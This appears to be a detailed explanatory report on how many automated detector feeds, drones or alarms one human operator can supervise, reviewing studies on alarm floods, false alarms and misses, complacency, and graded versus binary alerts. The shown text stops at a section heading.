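An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when fewer than 5 do. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering converts the averages into daily totals, with about 150 alarms a day likely to be acceptable and about 300 the "maximum manageable".

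Ten feeds in the staffing example produce seven alerts every 10 minutes, seven times the average recommended for plant alarms. By the plant standards, one person could supervise one feed, or just under three at the upper limit. The staffing estimate is higher mostly because a baggage operator only has to judge each alert, while a plant operator also has to fix the problem. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that a plant operator needs about 10 minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover.

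Only part of those 10 minutes can be work, because otherwise one alarm every 10 minutes would mean 100% utilisation and two would be impossible. The operator presumably spends much of the time waiting for a temperature or pressure to fall, and can do other things meanwhile. Chemical Engineering notes that operators can do some steps for several alarms at once, and that they can still do their other duties with one alarm per 10 minutes. In this respect, a plant operator is more like a ward nurse than an officer who only clears images.

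The 10-minute figure is an expectation about typical work, and the IChemE Safety Centre cites no experiment for it. The Centre also says that other industries should recalibrate the limits. A hospital or an airport can sensibly use the same method, timing what a proper response involves, but it would be a mistake to reuse the 10-minute figure.

### Five drones, twelve or a hundred

Estimates for drones vary even more than those for alarms, and again much of the variation comes from what the operator had to do. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) quote earlier estimates that one operator could control 4–5 vehicles or supervise up to 12. The lower figure applies when automation flies and navigates the vehicles and the operator manages the missions and onboard equipment. The figure of 12 comes from the missile experiment, where the operator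 only had to pick new targets for missiles already in flight.

Porat and colleagues studied how many drones one person could check for faults. All five participants had operated military drones for years. At first they called up one drone at a time and compared its readings with a paper checklist. Each drone took 5 minutes, so a round of five took about 25, and the participants said they couldn't imagine adding a sixth. Then the researchers put all the forms on the screen at once and marked abnormal values. The same people needed 2 minutes per drone, noticed most faults within about 5 seconds, and did equally well with ten drones. After further changes to the display, Porat and colleagues put the limit at 15. When operators also had to run the missions and control the equipment, the limit was three.

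Interaction also matters for road vehicles. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and passed any that needed help to a separate remote driver. They did best with five to seven cars and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to interfere, and handed over cars that didn't need help. The fan-out and utilisation calculations can't predict this, because in both a smaller load is always safer.

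The largest number comes from a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which swarms of small drones and ground robots searched mock towns. The main account is *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* by Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who answer "Yes!" On most days of the final exercise, in November 2021, one "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed 80 to 95 real vehicles and 30 or more simulated ones.

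Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that assigned groups of vehicles to tasks such as surveying a building. The commander started the plan phase by phase, then ordered further tasks as information came in. Software chose suitable vehicles for each task, and the commander did not have to drive them because they planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. Adams compared the job to a quarterback's choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. In fan-out terms, the commander interacted with perhaps a dozen tasks, each with a long neglect time, and the number of vehicles in each task hardly mattered until they got in each other's way.

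Software estimated the commander's workload every 5 seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, were in the overload range. In the 35 minutes when important visitors were watching and the team launched everything at once, the share was 16%. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload. This is a serious gap because the job consists largely of looking at things.

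Several other features make the result less general than the "Yes!" suggests. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. Other people swapped batteries, watched for accidents and relayed radio messages. Another team in the programme, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles, and its commander didn't give the swarm orders directly. Most importantly for detectors, the vehicles read printed tags that stood in for hostile people and bombs, so the commander hardly ever had to decide whether a detection was true. The exercise shows that one trained person can set a hundred machines to work, but it provides little evidence about whether one person can judge the reports of that many detectors.

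Evidence from ordinary operations is scarce. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report for the American aviation regulator, covers about 100 papers on people who supervise several vehicles. The number of vehicles ranged from two to 20, and none of the papers was a field study of the kind of mission that companies plan to fly. Very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft. ASSURE then ran a computer simulation of one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones, but the supervisor was also simulated.

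### What the formulas leave out

The M/M/1 queue improves on fan-out because it lets alerts bunch together by chance. In practice, alerts also bunch together because a single problem can trigger many of them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators received 300–400 alarms a day, which is at or somewhat above the "maximum manageable" average. During one incident they received 8,500, at 12 a minute. A staffing plan based on the daily average would have underestimated the alarm rate by a factor of about 50 when the alarms mattered most. Chemical Engineering suggests that an operator may be able to handle 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but only if the alarms are simple and there are not many such periods in a row.

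Detectors can also fail together. Suppose the operator with 10 feeds is at 70% utilisation, and the false-alarm rate of one feed doubles because its camera is dirty. Utilisation rises to 76%, which is manageable. If a software update or a change in the weather doubles the rate on all 10 feeds, they produce 82 alerts an hour. The operator can handle 60, so the queue grows by about 22 alerts every hour until someone intervenes. The DARPA team had this type of failure when its mobile network broke down repeatedly during one shift, and each time they had to restart every vehicle. Shared misses are worse in one way, because they create no extra work. If all 10 feeds use a detector that can't recognise a new type of weapon, none of them will raise an alert for it, and the operator's utilisation won't reveal the failure.

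Handling time also varies over a shift. One of the swarm commanders rated their own fatigue at 18 out of 100 at the start of a two-hour shift and 67 at the end. If fatigue made the operator in the staffing example take 75 seconds per alert instead of 60, utilisation would rise from 70% to 87% and the mean wait from 2.3 minutes to about 8.5. A modest slowdown lengthens the wait this much because the operator was already close to the range where waits rise steeply with utilisation.

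Recent changes in the number of feeds may also affect an operator's workload and accuracy. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of drone swarms and asked which colour of drone had vanished. After a small reduction in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than if the number had stayed the same. After an increase of eight or more drones, they were less accurate. The clips lasted 7 seconds, so it is uncertain how much these results apply to a working day. If similar effects occur at work, taking two feeds away from an overloaded operator may help less than calculated, and adding a sick colleague's eight feeds at once may do more harm.

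The largest omission from these calculations is the quality of the operator's decisions. Nehme and Cummings point out that neither version of the fan-out formula accounts for how well the whole system performs. Utilisation doesn't either, because it measures only how busy the operator is. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each alert instead of a minute appears able to serve 60 feeds instead of 10. That operator may be very skilled, or may have stopped looking at the images, as a long run of false alarms could well encourage them to do. In the example, more than 95% of alerts are false, so an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would miss every target but still be right more than 95% of the time and never keep an alert waiting.

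## How do false alarms and misses change what operators do?

After many false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all to later alerts, even true ones. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. The opposite failure is *complacency*. When a detector has rarely missed a target, the operator stops checking the material while the detector is silent, and so overlooks the target that it does miss.

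Setting a detector's threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, so the people who set it need to know which error harms the operator's work more. They also need to know how many errors the detector can make before the operator would do better without it.

### How bad does a detector have to be?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 data points from 20 studies of imperfect detectors, comparing people who had a detector with people doing the same task without one. The detector's benefit rose roughly linearly with its reliability, crossing zero at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that, people did worse with the detector than without it.

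Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold slightly higher, at about 0.75, and point out that people may keep relying on a detector below it even when they would do better to ignore its advice. In principle, an operator could ignore a bad detector and lose nothing.

The 0.70 crossover is an average over laboratory tasks, so it shouldn't be treated as a minimum standard for every detector. The crossover for a particular job depends on how well people do that job alone. Someone who finds 95% of faults on a single clear gauge would gain little from a detector that is right 75% of the time, but a guard watching 50 cameras misses so many incidents that a much weaker detector could help.

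Overall reliability is also a poor measure when targets are rare. If one bag in a thousand contains a threat, a detector that never alerts is 99.9% reliable but finds no threats. The airport detector's reliability is far above the crossover, even though most of its alerts are false. Two detectors with the same reliability can affect the operator quite differently, depending on which errors they make.

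### Two detectors that are right 60% of the time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target. They also watched a gauge and pressed a key when its value left a safe range, which they had to work out in their heads. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no detector, one had a perfect detector, and two had detectors that were right in 60% of trials:

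| | No detector | Perfect | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Final *d′*, person and detector together | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose detector gave many false alarms were the slowest and least accurate, and did significantly worse than those with no detector. They responded to 93% of the true alerts, but apparently only after reading the gauge themselves, and they accepted 35% of the false ones. Students whose detector missed most failures did about as well as those without a detector.

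Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but their comparison is somewhat uneven. The detector prone to false alarms sounded 72 times, and the one prone to misses sounded 8 times. When a detector flags only one failure in five, people do the task almost as if they had no detector. The students could also see the gauge all the time and make up for the misses. An officer who receives only flagged images can't, so a miss is much worse than a false alarm for that officer.

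The experiment also bears on a theoretical dispute. Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, argued that false alarms should reduce compliance because they make alerts less trustworthy, and that misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less trustworthy. If Meyer is right, an operator whose detector never misses can safely do other work until it sounds, however many false alarms it gives.

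The students behaved differently. Those whose detector gave many false alarms controlled the ball worse than those with a perfect detector, even in trials where the detector stayed silent. They seem to have kept checking the gauge even though their detector never missed a failure. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, and students whose detector missed most failures responded to its rare alerts as quickly as those with a perfect one.

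Eye tracking shows more directly where attention goes. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures. In quiet periods, pilots spent 6% of their time looking at the system gauges with a perfect detector, 11% with one prone to false alarms, 19% with one prone to misses and 13% with no detector. Compared with no detector, the perfect one reduced this time by 7 percentage points, while the one prone to false alarms reduced it by only 2.

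Workload made a large difference. In quiet periods, every group found all the failures. Of the failures that occurred while pilots were inspecting a target, those without a detector found 92%, those with the miss-prone detector 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone detector 42%. After an alert from the false-alarm-prone detector, busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds with the perfect detector. The percentages are rough because each pilot had only ten failures. The false-alarm-prone detector gave only three false alarms in the whole session, which seems too few to make pilots distrust it, but the researchers had told them beforehand which way it tended to err, and this may explain part of the effect.

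Distrust may spread because false alarms are more noticeable than misses. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an experiment in which both were equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after a red or green light had indicated whether to expect it. After every image, they learnt whether they and the light had been right.

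Students relied on the green light when 95% of red lights were correct but didn't use it at all when 75% were, although 90% of green lights were correct in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green light by the same amount had no effect on compliance with the red one. Visibility is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they have any reason to doubt the detector.

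The students also did worse than if they had copied the light every time. With the better detectors, copying the light would have given a *d′* of 3.03, but the students reached only 2.39 in the final block. People can therefore rely too little on a good detector as well as too much on a bad one.

### Ignoring alerts, checking them or obeying them

Dixon's students differed in the kind of detector error they faced. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) kept the detector the same and varied how many containers were faulty. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant and did mental arithmetic while a detector inspected the containers. It flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. When 5% of containers were faulty, only 10% of alerts were true. In the other groups, more containers were faulty,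 and 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alerts were true. The students knew these figures before they started, and they lost the same number of points for a wrong decision whether it was a miss or a false alarm.

In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alert. They acted on nearly all alerts when 70% or 90% were true. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on practically all of them.

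Students who acted on only some alerts lost points. Suppose 30% of alerts are true and the operator can't tell which. Ignoring them all is right 70% of the time. Acting on a random 30% of them is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. The students in this group who mixed their responses acted on 47% of alerts, which by the same calculation is right about 51% of the time. They seem to have been reluctant to ignore alarms.

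In the second experiment, students could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about 8 seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Most students checked nearly every alert, even in the group where 90% of alerts were false. In the two groups with the fewest true alerts, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alerts.

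Students made better decisions when fewer of the alerts were true. They were right about 98% of alerts when only 10% were true, but 82% when 70% were true, because they then accepted many alerts without checking. Because of the extra checking, students in the groups where half or fewer of the alerts were true completed about 19% less arithmetic than in the first experiment.

Manzey and colleagues then tried to bring the cry-wolf effect back. Making each check take about 14 seconds hardly changed the pattern, but adding a third task did. When 10% of alerts were true, students now ignored most of them, and when 70% were true, they mostly acted without checking. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. This is the most important result of the four experiments for anyone who wants to give an operator more detectors, because being able to check alerts protects against the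 cry-wolf effect only while the operator has time to do it, and each extra feed leaves less time. It is less certain how well this applies to real jobs, where a check often takes longer and doesn't always give a clear answer.

In the second experiment, students also checked silences much more often when a few more of them were misses. They checked almost none when 98% of the silences were correct, but about 40% when 93% were. With the third task, they checked only about 9% of the silences that were 93% correct.

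These results also complicate the dispute about compliance and reliance, because the students who left practically all silences unchecked had received nine false alerts for every true one. If false alarms always undermined trust in silence, these students should have checked the most. They may have checked so little because they had seen a table showing that 98% of silences were correct, whereas Wiczorek's students had to learn from experience how often silences were correct. Manzey and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiments to settle the question. False alarms probably can reduce reliance, but not in every job, and good information about the silences may prevent it.

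Schuler combined data from 22 studies in which people used a detector while doing another task. When the share of true alerts was 10 percentage points higher, the share that people obeyed without checking was about 7 points higher and the share they checked was about 5 points lower. For silences (periods without an alert), a 10-point increase in the share that were correct was associated with about 9 points more reliance and 9 points less checking. The average person switched from mostly checking alerts to mostly following them when about 70% were true, and made the same switch for silences when about 60% were correct.

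These switch points are rough, because only three of the articles had data on how often people checked alerts, and only two on how often they checked silences. Schuler notes that the 70% for alerts is close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover. This is probably a coincidence, because Schuler's figure is the share of alerts that are true, while Wickens and Dixon's is the share of all judgements that are correct. For the airport detector, the first is 16% and the second is 95%.

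### When silence is nearly always right

In the classic experiment on complacency (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers controlled a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected any faults. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to notice. They noticed about a third of these failures when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well even when reliability was constant, so complacency, like the cry-wolf effect, depended on having other work to do.

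Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested systems that were closer to perfect and found that people monitored them less well as reliability increased. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares good automation to a tall tree, which falls harder than a short one, because operators are less prepared for failures in systems that usually perform better.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) studies the first error after a run of correct advice and distinguishes two forms the failure can take. The system may give wrong advice, which people follow because of *automation bias*, or it may give no advice when it should, which people fail to notice because they are complacent. A false alarm that the operator accepts is wrong advice, and a missed weapon is missing advice.

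An operator who doesn't check items the detector left unflagged may be making a sensible choice rather than being complacent. Only one in 1,882 of the bags that the airport detector doesn't flag contains a threat. At 15 seconds per image, a screener who checked all of them would spend nearly eight hours for each threat, and would probably still miss some threats because of the low-prevalence effect.

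Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they look less often than the task justifies. By that standard, a missed target alone doesn't prove complacency, since even someone who looks as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere. An airport may decide that finding a bomb is worth eight hours of screeners' time. If so, it has to give them those hours, because they are unlikely to find the time while answering alerts from other lanes.

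### Nurses and air traffic controllers

Nurses who hear too many alarms become less responsive to them, which hospitals call *alarm fatigue*. According to *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), earlier research found that 85–99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

False alarms are a different problem from valid alarms that require no action, such as one triggered when a crying child's heart races. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) counted the two separately in a children's hospital. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% required action. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% required action. A better sensor would remove the invalid alarms, but nearly all the remaining alarms on the ward would still require no action.

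The same researchers found that nurses responded more slowly the more unnecessary alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but a very sick patient produces both more alarms and more work, so the nurses may have been slow because they were busy.

Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses at work for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* and found that they took more than 10 minutes on average to respond to an alarm. Fewer than 1% of alarms required action. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), the recordings covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms. Nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. They could evidently tell many of the urgent alarms from the rest, though a minute is still a long time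 if a heart has stopped. HealthDay also reports that nurses responded more slowly at the end of the working day.

Nurses may have to respond slowly to many alarms to get through a shift. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, of which as few as 1% are clinically important. At those rates, a nurse with four patients would hear about 300 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about three of them clinically important. If each alarm took a minute to check, the nurse would spend five hours checking them.

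Air traffic controllers also get many false alarms, but one study found no cry-wolf effect among them. When two aircraft seem likely to come too close, software shows the controller a conflict alert. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar tracks from around 495 such alerts, of which 45% were false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the same research, reports that the sample came from five control facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later to true alerts. Often they had already redirected an aircraft before the alert appeared.

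This fits the laboratory results rather well. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so when an alert appears they usually already know whether it is true, and checking takes almost no effort. An operator who looks at a feed only after an alert doesn't have this prior knowledge, so we shouldn't expect the same result.

The false-alert rates were also moderate, between 28% and 58% depending on the facility. With so few facilities, a weak effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Other systems have higher rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisances. At a West African centre described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of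 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, so even a highly skilled controller would have had little reason to pay attention to them.

### When it makes sense to ignore an alert

Is an operator who ignores alerts being careless? Schuler sets out a rule, due to Yang, that compares the expected value of ignoring an alert with that of checking it. It assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are true. Then:

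- value of checking = *p* × (value of a hit) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a correct rejection) − (cost of checking)
- value of ignoring = (1 − *p*) × (value of a correct rejection) − *p* × (cost of a miss)

The term for correct rejections is the same in both and drops out, so checking is better when:

*p* > (cost of checking) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Similarly, the operator should act without checking when *p* is high enough that a check would seldom prevent a mistake. Suppose a hit or correct rejection earns one point, a miss or false alarm loses one point, and a check takes away half a point. The operator should then ignore alerts when less than 25% are true, check them when 25% to 75% are true, and act immediately when more than 75% are true. Schuler tested 125 students on a simulated drone task and found that their behaviour moved towards this rule as they gained experience.

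In Manzey's second experiment, a right decision was worth 4 points more than a wrong one. A check took 8 seconds, long enough to earn a little over 1 point from arithmetic at the rate students worked in the first experiment. By the rule, ignoring alerts earned more than checking them when fewer than about 29% were true. Students who checked nearly every alert when 10% were true lost points, although most people would want the operator of a real chemical plant to check as they did.

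At work, missing a target is usually much worse than doing an unnecessary check. In the example with one gun in 300,000 bags, nearly 16,000 alerts sounded for each gun. By the rule, a screener should ignore the alerts only if missing a gun is less bad than doing 16,000 checks, which would take about 67 hours at 15 seconds each. An airport would presumably pay for 67 hours of work to find a gun, so it can be wrong to ignore alerts even when almost all of them are false.

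However, the downside of checking an alert depends on what else the operator could be doing. A nurse with one quiet patient loses almost nothing by looking at a monitor, but one who has to leave a patient in difficulty may lose a great deal. Adding detectors increases the downside of every check because other alerts are waiting. An operator who checked every alert with five feeds might therefore be right to ignore some with twenty. The organisation would then be wrong to blame the operator for a miss that its staffing made likely.

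Operators also have to know *p*, and they can't learn it from experience where targets are very rare. A screener who has seen 5,000 false alerts and no true one can't tell whether one alert in 10,000 is true or none are. Graded alerts might at least let the operator ignore only the weak ones.

Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from operators who cannot check an alert. If misses have serious consequences, they recommend requiring operators to act on every alert, as airline pilots must with commands to climb or descend from their collision-avoidance system. If more than half of the alerts are true, the researchers would automate the response, because people act on nearly all such alerts anyway.

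## Do graded alerts work better than plain alarms?

A graded alert shows how likely it is to be true, so an operator can act on the strongest alerts, check the doubtful ones and give the weakest little time. In experiments, people treat the levels differently, and they often make better decisions or get more of their other work done. But these gains don't always appear, and in one direct comparison a binary alarm with a stricter threshold did better than the graded alert. The main experiments did not test whether graded alerts let one person supervise more feeds.

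### One score, several thresholds

A graded alert can use the same detector as a plain alarm. The software compares the detector's score with two or more thresholds instead of one and shows a different signal for each range.

Take the airport detector that flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, with a threat in 1% of bags. Suppose the developers keep its threshold and add two stricter ones, which only 1% and 0.1% of harmless bags exceed. If the scores follow normal curves of equal spread, 83% of threats exceed the 1% threshold and 58% exceed the 0.1% threshold. Out of 100 alerts, the operator then gets roughly these:

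| Level | Alerts | Threats | Harmless bags | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 12 | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Middle | 19 | 4 | 15 | 21% |
| Bottom | 69 | 2 | 67 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 16 | 84 | 16% |

Each level has its own positive predictive value, which Bayes' rule gives from the share of threats and the share of harmless bags that score within its range. For the middle level:

P(threat | middle level) = (0.83 − 0.58) × 0.01 / ((0.83 − 0.58) × 0.01 + (0.01 − 0.001) × 0.99) ≈ 0.22

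(The table has 21% because it rounds to whole alerts.)

Suppose that a full check takes a minute, and that sending a bag to be searched or glancing at an image takes 10 seconds. With a binary alarm, the officer has to check all 100 alerts, which takes 100 minutes. With the graded alert, the officer can send the 12 top-level bags straight to a search, check the 19 in the middle and glance at the 69 in the bottom level, which takes about 33 minutes. However, two of the searches are unnecessary, and the officer may miss one or both of the threats in the bottom level.

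An officer who ignored the bottom level altogether would miss 12 threats over 10,000 bags, on top of the five that the detector doesn't flag at all. A binary alarm with the 1% threshold would miss the same 17. So an operator who ignores the bottom level is in effect using a stricter binary alarm, but can still check the weak alerts if there is time.

When targets are very rare, even most top-level alerts are false alarms. With one gun in 300,000 bags, about one top-level alert in 500 would be true. That is much better than one in 16,000 for all alerts together, but still too low to justify acting without checking. The developers could raise the top threshold until 83% of top-level alerts were true again, but fewer than 1% of guns would then reach it, assuming the scores still follow the normal curves that far out. Experimenters avoid this problem by making targets common, so their participants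 can usually obey top-level alerts safely.

### Better decisions about each alert

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) and tested them on four people. The participants did a tracking task while deciding whether the numbers on a four-element display indicated a signal. To help with that decision, they were given a coloured or spoken alarm that was either binary or had four levels, from silence through "possible signal" and "likely signal" to "urgent signal". According to Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, the four levels improved decisions about the numbers when the tracking was hard, but had no effect on the tracking itself. With only four participants, these results are no more than suggestive.

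*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) provides stronger evidence. Thirty students did two simulated flying tasks and responded to engine alarms on a separate screen. They could ignore each alarm or look up the engine readings. Each session had 100 alarms, of which 18 were true. In the binary version, all 100 looked and sounded alike. In the graded version, 16 alarms were labeled "DANGER", of which 14 were true, and 84 were labeled "WARNING", of which four were true.

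With the binary alarm, students looked up the readings after 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, so they were choosing almost at random. With the graded alarm, they did so after 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. They therefore followed up about 14 of the 18 true alarms in 37 checks with the graded alarm, compared with 10 in 54 checks with the binary alarm. The improvement in responses to true alarms was larger when the workload was high. *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload* (Bustamante, 2005), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that students also did the engine-monitoring task better with the graded alarm.

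Even with the graded alarm, the students failed to follow up on about four true alarms per session. Most of these were probably "WARNING" alarms, because only 5% of those were true and the students ignored about three-quarters of them.

In 2014 Wiczorek and Manzey compared binary alarms with graded alerts in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues had used to study how people ignore and check alarms. Sixty people did arithmetic while a detector inspected containers, 30% of which were faulty. Half of the participants could not check the detector's judgement. Among these, the group with a binary alarm acted on about two-thirds of its alerts, though only 43% of all its alerts were true. For the group with a graded alert, 88% of red alarms were true and participants acted on 99% of them, while 29% of amber warnings were true and participants acted on 31% of them. The group with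 the graded alert made fewer wrong decisions than those with the binary alarm.

Would more levels help further? In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students a binary alarm, three levels or four levels, counting the green "all clear" as a level. The students could not check the containers. For every 100 containers, they received and acted on these alerts:

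| System | Alert | Alerts | Faulty containers among them | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alert levels than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, but the number of faulty containers missed did not differ significantly. If students had chosen at random within each level, they would have repaired about 16 faulty containers with the binary alarm, 17 or 18 with three levels and 20 with four. With only about 15 students per group, differences of this size could easily have gone undetected.

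Students given four alert levels acted on all the red alerts, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow ones, so in effect they used only two levels. A binary alarm with its threshold at the amber level might therefore work just as well.

### A stricter binary alarm

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this possibility in *Do we really need more stages?* with 60 students in the same simulated plant, again without any way to check. They compared the three-level and four-level systems with two binary alarms. The lenient alarm had the usual low threshold, and 43% of its alerts were true. The strict alarm sounded only for containers that the four-level system would have marked amber or red, and 69% of its alerts were true.

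Students using the strict binary alarm had the highest *d′* and missed significantly fewer faulty containers than any other group, even though the detector itself missed more of them. Students using the four-level alert had a higher *d′* than those using the lenient binary alarm, but the three-level alert's advantage over the lenient alarm was not significant. The students did about the same amount of arithmetic with all four systems.

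The strict alarm led to fewer misses than the lenient one, even though it flagged fewer faulty containers, because the students acted on every strict alarm. By the figures in the table, it failed to flag about seven of the 30 faulty containers, so the students missed only those seven. The lenient alarm failed to flag only one, but students who acted on 38 of its 68 alarms chosen at random would also miss about 13 of the faulty containers it did flag, for a total of about 14.

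The students could only repair a container or leave it alone, and either type of error lost them two points, so the best policy was to repair whenever the alert was more likely than not to be true. This policy sorts alert levels into two groups, however many levels there are, so a graded alert can't beat a binary alarm with the right threshold. More levels can help if the operator has a third option, such as checking, or has other information to combine with the alert. They can also help if the downside of acting changes during the shift, for example when a search team is busy.

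The strict alarm would be a poor choice where misses are much more serious than false alarms. If missing a faulty container were five times as bad as making an unnecessary repair, students should have acted on the yellow alerts too, because 18% of them were true. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would accept an alarm set to miss some targets, and they recommend four levels as a compromise. Adding more levels would probably help little, since in a 1991 experiment they cite, Shurtleff found no significant differences between four, six and eight levels.

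### Time saved on each alert

The other half of Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could check a container by opening a picture of it. Those with the binary alarm checked 92% of the alerts. Those with the graded alert checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the other red alarms at once. Both groups made about equally few wrong decisions, so grading the alerts did not improve detection when people could check. Graded alerts did leave more time for the arithmetic, and participants who had them completed more of it, whether or not they could check.

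Each participant received 68 alerts. Participants in the binary group made about 63 checks each and those in the graded group about 54, a modest reduction of 14%. In the airport example, most of the saved time came from the bottom level, where only 3% of alerts were true. The chemical plant had no such level, and its warnings were true 29% of the time, too often to skip them lightly.

Graded alerts also can't save time on alarms that operators already ignore. Wiczorek and colleagues tested alerts with up to four levels and found no improvement in students' arithmetic. They suggest this was because students with the binary alarm were already ignoring nearly half of the alerts.

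Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments on a cockpit display and found no general advantage for graded alerts. Each experiment had 12 student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small map of nearby air traffic. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within three miles. The binary alert was either the color red or a voice saying "conflict conflict". The graded alert added a level for close calls, which was either amber or a voice saying "traffic traffic".

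The detector made equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second. The graded alert did not make pilots faster or more accurate overall in either experiment, and in the first, their tracking errors were about 7% larger with the graded alert. When tracking was difficult, the condition in which Sorkin and colleagues had found a benefit, the graded alert slowed pilots' responses in the first experiment and made them less accurate in the second.

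The reason may be that red alerts in the graded version were about as reliable as binary alerts. In the first experiment, 81% of red alerts were true, compared with 78% of binary alerts. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. About half of the amber alerts were true, and they marked the aircraft that were hardest to judge by eye. The pilots therefore had an extra signal to interpret but no better reason to trust the red one. In the chemical plant, by contrast, 88% of top-level alerts were true, compared with 43% of binary alarms. Graded alerts seem worthwhile only if the levels differ enough to justify different responses.

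Wiczorek and Manzey also question whether the cockpit alerts should count as likelihood alarms, since the levels depended on how close the aircraft would come. A pilot could reasonably read amber as "less dangerous" rather than "less certain". However, Colcombe ran four experiments with this type of display, and graded alerts did not offset the harm that false alarms did to the pilots' other task. In some of these experiments, that task was remembering information instead of tracking a target.

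### Which number to show

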